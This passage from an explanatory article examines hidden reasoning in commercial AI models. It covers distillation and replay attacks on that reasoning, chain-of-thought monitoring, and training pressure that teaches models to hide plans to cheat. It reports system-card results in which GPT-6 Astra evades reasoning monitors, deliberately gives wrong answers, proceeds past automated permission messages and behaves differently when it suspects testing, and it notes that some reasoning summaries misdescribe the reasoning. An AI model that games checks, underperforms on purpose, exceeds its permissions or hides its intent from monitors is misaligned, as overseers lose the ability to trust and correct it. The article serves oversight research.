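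A better compromise is to round the count for each request and give the exact total once a month. The customer can then check the total, but a distiller can't use it to judge individual copies. Rounding to the nearest 1,000 tokens changes the apparent cost of a request by at most 2.5 cents. If the account balance updates after every request, the provider would have to round that too, because the customer could otherwise calculate the exact count from the change.

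Customers can't see the reasoning text, so they have to trust the provider's token count, even when it is exact. The block's size offers a rough check. If a customer pays for 12,000 tokens, the block should contain about 48 kilobytes, and a much smaller one would be suspicious. Padding removes this check. The texts that Panfilov's group recovered allowed a better one. Their median length matched the reported count, which suggests that the copies were complete and that the providers had billed correctly. This check ended when the providers fixed the flaw that had exposed the texts.

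### Rebuilding the reasoning from what customers see

Someone distilling a model doesn't necessarily need its hidden reasoning. In the experiment mentioned at the beginning, from *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026), a small student model scored 76.0% on MATH500 after training on reasoning rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's output, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. The 10,000 queries cost $173.28.

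The gain of 7.6 points overstates what the student learned, because training on bare answers had lowered its score from an initial 71.2%. The student reached 72.2% when trained instead on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose reasoning anyone can read. Access to GPT-5.4 mini added only 3.8 points to that. On JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, both methods reached 43.7%.

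GPT-5.4 mini was a poor target for showing a large effect because R1 is about as good. Zhang and colleagues got clearer results when the model that rebuilt the reasoning had learned only from a much weaker open model. Trained on the rebuilt reasoning, the student scored 73.2% on MATH500, ten points more than when it was trained on the weaker model's own reasoning. The extra skill must have come largely from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries.

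Another test used R1 as the target. R1's real reasoning is public, so this test directly measures what a distiller loses by not having it. The reconstruction again started from the weaker model. The table shows the student's scores in per cent.

| Student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| Answers only | 61.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
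| Rebuilt reasoning | 71.8 | 36.3 | 30.9 |
| Real reasoning | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

On MATH500, even the real reasoning hardly helped the student, so the near-tie there means little. On the other two benchmarks, the rebuilt reasoning improved the student about half as much as the real reasoning did, so hiding the text had a limited effect.

A provider could also withhold the summaries. In the GPT-5.4 mini experiment, this lowered the student's score from 76.0% to 71.8% on MATH500 and from 43.7% to 41.6% on JEEBench. Withholding them would remove part of the distiller's gain, but it would also leave all other customers without any readable account of the reasoning.

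### What changes if the distiller keeps training

A serious competitor would probably follow distillation with reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that defences look stronger than they are because researchers test the student model before this step. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeed. The model has to find a correct solution before training can reinforce it.

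Approximate reasoning helps here. A student model that learns from it might solve a hard problem only 2% of the time, so an ordinary test would show almost no improvement. But in 64 attempts, the student has a 73% chance of finding at least one correct solution, and reinforcement learning can then make such solutions more frequent. If the student had no chance of solving the problem, more attempts wouldn't help.

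*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* defines the "reasoning boundary" as the hardest problems a model can solve given many attempts. It recommends testing defences at that boundary, because a student model's accuracy on the first attempt doesn't show how much it could improve with more training.

Javaheri and colleagues tested this with summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. A weak, ordinary model expanded these into full reasoning without the special training that Zhang's group had used. For comparison, the researchers recovered the real hidden reasoning with a variant of the replay attack. After reinforcement learning, student models first trained on the expanded summaries did about as well as those first trained on the real reasoning. The researchers could not make this comparison for Gemini because Google had already blocked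 the attack.

Antidistillation sampling, a defence that subtly changes a model's output to make it less useful for training other models, showed a similar pattern. At settings that reduced the protected model's performance by 10% or 30%, the student model was worse after distillation but had almost caught up after reinforcement learning. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, and it reduced the protected model's performance by 86%.

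All the student models had at most three billion parameters and trained on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use on tasks without clear answers, so the quality of the original reasoning may matter more there. A larger student might also learn details from the real text that a three-billion-parameter model can't use.

Other results are less favourable to distillers. In *DistillGuard* (2026), removing the reasoning from a model's output reduced a student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4%, but had no effect on programming. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model reconstructing the reasoning behind a known answer tends to state the answer early and then justify it. In one comparison, 47% of texts written with the answer gave it within the first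 fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% of texts written without it. Students trained on texts written with the answer scored lower, though an instruction to derive the answer first removed about two-thirds of the disadvantage.

Zhang's group found the opposite in some tests, where models trained on rebuilt reasoning did better than those trained on R1's real reasoning because the rebuilt version left out the dead ends. Their reconstruction model, which had been trained on real reasoning, wrote about 5,000 tokens per text, while the same model without that training wrote about 1,000. The quality of the reconstruction model may explain much of the disagreement.

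### What secrecy of the exact text still protects

Rebuilt reasoning can draw only on the question, the answer, the summary and the rebuilding model's own knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues compared their rebuilt texts with R1's real reasoning, the overlap in words was about 53%. That is enough to teach a student model how to approach an equation, but not to recover a password that appears only in the hidden text, or hazardous details that the answer leaves out and the rebuilding model doesn't already know.

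Hiding a model's reasoning does a lot to protect private data. When Otroshi Shahreza switched on reasoning in the open model Qwen3 8B, the share of answers that leaked protected records fell from 55% to 42%. But 65% of the replies contained such records in either the answer or the reasoning. In 23% of replies, the records appeared only in the reasoning, so hiding it would have kept them from the user.

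Secrecy helps less against distillation, and how much it helps depends on the competitor. If Zhang's results with R1 apply to stronger models, a competitor that stops after distillation might lose about half of the benefit. A competitor that can also afford reinforcement learning might lose very little, at least in mathematics. The exact text may not be the best training material for a small student model, since Luo and colleagues found that weaker models struggled to use GPT-6 Astra's terse reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues expect summaries to be similarly useful for copying long programming work, but they haven't tested this.

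## Who can audit reasoning that users cannot read?

Hiding a model's reasoning from distillers also hides it from people with good reason to read it. Suppose a company's agent deletes a customer database during routine maintenance. The log of tool calls shows what the agent did, but the hidden reasoning might show whether the model misread its instructions, obeyed a command planted in a file or knowingly broke a rule.

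Four parties could want to audit the reasoning: the company, the provider, outside evaluators (such as government institutes that test models) and regulators. What each can see depends partly on how the provider handles it.

| Auditor | Encrypted blocks | Server storage | Ephemeral reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Answers, tool calls and any summaries, plus blocks it can't read | Answers, tool calls and any summaries | Answers, tool calls and any summaries |
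| Provider's monitors | The reasoning while the model runs, and again if the client returns the block | The reasoning while the model runs and for as long as it stays in storage | The reasoning until the turn ends |
| Outside evaluators | What the provider shows them, including old blocks it agrees to decrypt | What the provider shows them, including stored reasoning | What the provider shows or records during a test |
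| Regulators | The provider's reports, and blocks that only the provider can decrypt | The provider's reports, and stored reasoning if the law compels the provider to hand it over | The provider's reports |

With encrypted blocks, the company has the block and the provider has the key, so an investigation needs both. If the company deletes its log or the provider deletes the key, nobody can read the reasoning. With server storage, the provider can investigate alone, but the company has to trust the provider's account of what the reasoning contained. With ephemeral reasoning, investigators have only what the provider's monitors recorded.

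In all three designs, the provider's software can read the reasoning while the model works, but its employees may see much less of it, as under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

### How chain-of-thought monitoring works

Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. About forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations made the original case for it in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). In their description, an automated monitor reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious, and the provider can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely.

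They give two reasons why this could work. The first is that models need to write things down to solve hard problems. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Results from a late layer can reach an early one only as written tokens, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text. If a harmful plan takes that many steps, some of the plan should appear in the reasoning.

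The second reason is that models often write down what they intend out of habit, even when they may not need to. Researchers have found phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in the reasoning of models that went on to misbehave. This habit offers weaker protection because further training could remove it.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may still miss misconduct, because some harmful acts take little thought and a model may write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring in addition to other safety measures.

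### How training can hide a model's intent

A developer whose monitor catches a model planning to cheat will be tempted to train the model not to write such plans. This can make matters worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns a reward of 1 for passing a set of software tests. It passes 30% of the time if it works honestly and 90% if it tampers with the tests. The developer subtracts 1 whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning. The average rewards are then

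*honest work: 0.3*

*cheating, with the plan written down: 0.9 − 1 = −0.1*

*cheating, with the plan left out: 0.9*

If the model can cheat without writing down the plan, training will favour cheating that way. The monitor would stop raising alarms, and the developer might conclude that the cheating had stopped.

Korbak and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues on this danger, and warn that even training for shorter or tidier reasoning could make the reasoning a less faithful record of how the model decides. Panfilov and colleagues also cite a May 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog about training runs that accidentally graded the reasoning.

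Training can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people may change the reasoning too. People who see the reasoning while they rate answers may reward models whose reasoning looks agreeable. And if developers fix every training task in which a monitor catches cheating, the remaining cheating will be the kind the monitor misses.

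Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that some forms of training the reasoning would make models behave much better, which could justify a small loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour). They say researchers don't yet know how much training pressure on the reasoning is safe.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI now monitors more of its traffic, but monitoring has become less reliable with its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The *Safety overview* for Astra (3 September 2026) announced that the company had extended monitoring to all outside requests in which the model uses tools, at "significant compute cost". It also reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

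The evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also includes results from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: followed an instruction about its own reasoning, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| UK AISI: followed a similar instruction | 48% | 93% |
| UK AISI: length of mathematics problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
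| OpenAI: deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor that saw only the reasoning, after the model was told to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

In one test, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra filled its reasoning with sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered a history question correctly. The reassurance in the title of an earlier OpenAI article, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, no longer holds for Astra.

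The higher figure for mathematics weakens the argument from necessity, because the more a model can do without writing out its reasoning, the more it can also misbehave that way. UK AISI warns that the figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

Astra's ability to hide what it is doing has limits. OpenAI asked it to do a programming task while secretly solving hard mathematics problems that required written reasoning. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected the secret work. In a test of sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's systems, a specialised monitor with the same access caught almost all of the sabotage. However, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of the deliberate wrong answers from either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance.

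Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to misbehave or evade the monitor, so they show what Astra can do, not how often it does it. More worryingly, when researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less reasoning, even though they hadn't asked it to hide anything. In some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that could also see its actions still caught every attack.

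OpenAI doesn't know why Astra has gained this control. It is "fairly confident" that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, yet Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning. Avoiding direct grading therefore doesn't seem to be enough to keep reasoning readable, though it may be necessary.

OpenAI also says it is confident that changes to the model's architecture aren't the main cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can run information through the same layers several times before writing a token. Several safety experts worried less about the effect on Astra than that other companies might follow and take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard on monitorability.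 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

### What customers lose by not seeing the reasoning

OpenAI's tests also suggest how much customers lose when they can't read the reasoning. Monitors that could read it along with the actions and final outputs did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions and outputs, which is roughly what a customer sees.

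How much auditors need the hidden reasoning depends on the type of misconduct. Highly destructive acts are usually obvious without it, and a company could detect a deleted database from its own logs. But if an agent deliberately did poor work on a safety test, the result would look much like an honest mistake, and the reasoning might be the only evidence of intent.

Reading the reasoning gave monitors a smaller advantage with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors with full access did worse, while monitors that saw only actions did better. Some of that improvement came from quirks in the tests, and some from Astra hiding stolen figures more clumsily than Sol did. Still, if this trend continues, action logs will become more important to auditors and hidden reasoning less so.

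OpenAI is studying an alternative, activation monitoring, which examines the numbers inside the network while it runs. Those numbers never leave the provider's servers, so customers would depend on the provider even more.

### Do the summaries match the reasoning?

Customers who can't read a model's reasoning may be able to read a summary of it. But when Panfilov and colleagues decoded reasoning for their study, they noticed that some summaries misdescribed it.

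The main example is a geometry problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. In its summary, Claude Opus 4.8 appears to work towards a solution step by step, starting with the law of cosines. But the recovered reasoning identifies the question as a known competition problem and states the correct answer, 60, before any working.

The summary therefore omits information an evaluator would want, because remembering an answer doesn't show that a model can solve the problem. The working may have been a real check rather than the after-the-fact justification that Panfilov and colleagues describe. The recovered text also contains doubts about the model's memory, a wrong year for the problem and a decision to calculate the answer after all.

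The researchers report finding a considerable number of unfaithful summaries, but they give no count, and they chose the example themselves. They also relied on recovered text, which may contain copying errors. The example shows that a summary can mislead, but not how often this happens.

A second example shows reasoning from GPT-5 that is hard to read, with missing words and odd repetitions such as "need need". The same repetition appears in a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning that OpenAI published. This suggests that the recovered text preserves a real pattern in the reasoning of OpenAI's models, although GPT-5.6 Luna did the copying and may have added the repetition. A fluent summary of such text could mislead a customer into thinking the original was clear.

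Even a perfect summary of the reasoning may omit what influenced the model, because the reasoning itself may omit it. In one of OpenAI's tests with health questions, a patient's stated opinion changed Astra's answers, but the reasoning contained grounds for them that appeared independent of that opinion.

And some summaries never arrive. UK AISI found that up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. Suppose the reasoning reveals misconduct in 80% of cases, the customer receives a summary for 20% of requests, and a summary keeps the revealing detail 90% of the time. The customer's chance of seeing it is

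*0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 14%*

compared with 80% for someone who can read the reasoning itself.

### What outside evaluators and regulators get

Evaluators see the actual reasoning only if the provider lets them. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, three days with a nearly final version of Astra. Apollo could see the reasoning for two of those days.

Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions alone suggest a great improvement, but Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% of samples at one of its highest settings and 51% at the highest. Astra might have behaved well because it suspected that someone was watching, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

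Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it could not check whether Sol had been equally suspicious. For comparison, it had to use the older GPT-5.5, which mentioned the possibility of a test in 28% of samples at the first of those settings.

UK AISI also read some of Astra's raw reasoning. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra sometimes asked for permission, received only an automated message and went ahead anyway. In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it recognised the message as automated, so it had not mistaken it for approval. But Astra also often considered whether the whole environment was simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected its actions. UK AISI ran out of time to test how well monitors could catch Astra during longer tasks.

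Regulators usually have to rely on documents. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model by the time it reaches the market. According to TNW, the report covers the company's evaluations, its safeguards and the findings of external evaluators, and includes five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

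Five samples can help a regulator judge whether an evaluation was realistic, but they are unlikely to reveal rare misconduct. If a model misbehaves in 0.17% of runs, as Astra did in Apollo's task, the chance that at least one of five samples includes a case is

*1 − (1 − 0.0017)<sup>5</sup> = 0.85%*

TNW also points out that only inputs and outputs remain when reasoning no longer appears as text. Adding the reasoning to the samples would let the AI Office check a company's claims about monitorability, but it would not help much with a model that writes down very little of its reasoning.

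### Should providers hide reasoning at all?

Hiding the reasoning protects the developer's investment from distillers and lets a model think about a dangerous subject without giving the details to the user. Korbak and colleagues also argue that if everyone could read the reasoning, an ugly passage could embarrass the company or lead to a lawsuit. The company would then have a strong incentive to train the reasoning to look safe, which could make it useless to monitors. Hiding the reasoning may therefore help keep it honest. Korbak and colleagues take no position on whether developers should show it to users.

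Panfilov and colleagues are more critical of hiding reasoning, because customers can't see private data or planted instructions in it when it is encrypted. They also argue that, on safety grounds alone, many users would provide better oversight than a few specialists. Luo and colleagues add that a correct answer can come from sound or faulty reasoning, and nobody can tell which without reading the reasoning. This matters when someone has to justify each step of a conclusion.

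The disagreement about safety is over whether extra readers would catch more misconduct than would be hidden under the pressure of publicity, and neither side has measured this. Researchers could start by comparing closed models with open ones such as DeepSeek's, whose reasoning anyone can read. OpenAI has published data and code for many of its monitorability tests for others to use, though some rely on private data. The comparison would still be difficult because open and closed models differ in many other ways.

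The privacy argument doesn't depend on that comparison. A customer's password isn't the provider's trade secret. If one appears in the reasoning, the provider could warn the customer without publishing the rest.

### Options between secrecy and openness

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider leaving the reasoning of older models unencrypted. Customers and researchers could then check summaries against the original text, and competitors would gain less from this reasoning than from that of the newest models. Providers should do this only for new requests, because making old blocks readable would expose every secret in the logs that people have already published.

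However, older models may reveal little about current ones. In OpenAI's control test, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases and Astra in 60.9%. An older model's reasoning can also contain hazardous details. And a company that promised to publish a model's reasoning after two years would have a reason to train that reasoning to look harmless from the start.

Evaluators could read the reasoning under supervision on the provider's computers without taking copies, which would limit the risk of distillation. OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo and UK AISI show that a provider can grant access before a release. These arrangements would be more useful if evaluators had weeks instead of days and could also read the previous model's reasoning.

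Providers could also tell customers when personal data enters the hidden reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues call this a minimum. A classifier could check the text before the server encrypts it and return a notice such as "contains an access key". The customer would then know to delete the block before sharing the log. This would work with zero data retention, because the check needs no stored copy. It might add little cost where a monitor already reads the reasoning.

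False alarms would be a problem, as they were in the scan of public logs. The notice could also show a thief which blocks in a stolen log are worth decoding, so the client should store it separately from the log.

Panfilov and colleagues want providers to state exactly which cryptographic guarantees protect the data. A useful statement would include the encryption method, the users, sessions and models each block is tied to, and the lifetime of the keys. Publishing this shouldn't help attackers much, since well-designed encryption relies on keeping the key secret, not the method. Customers could test some of the promises, for example by sending one account's block from an unrelated account. An independent auditor would have to inspect the provider's systems to confirm that old keys have been deleted.
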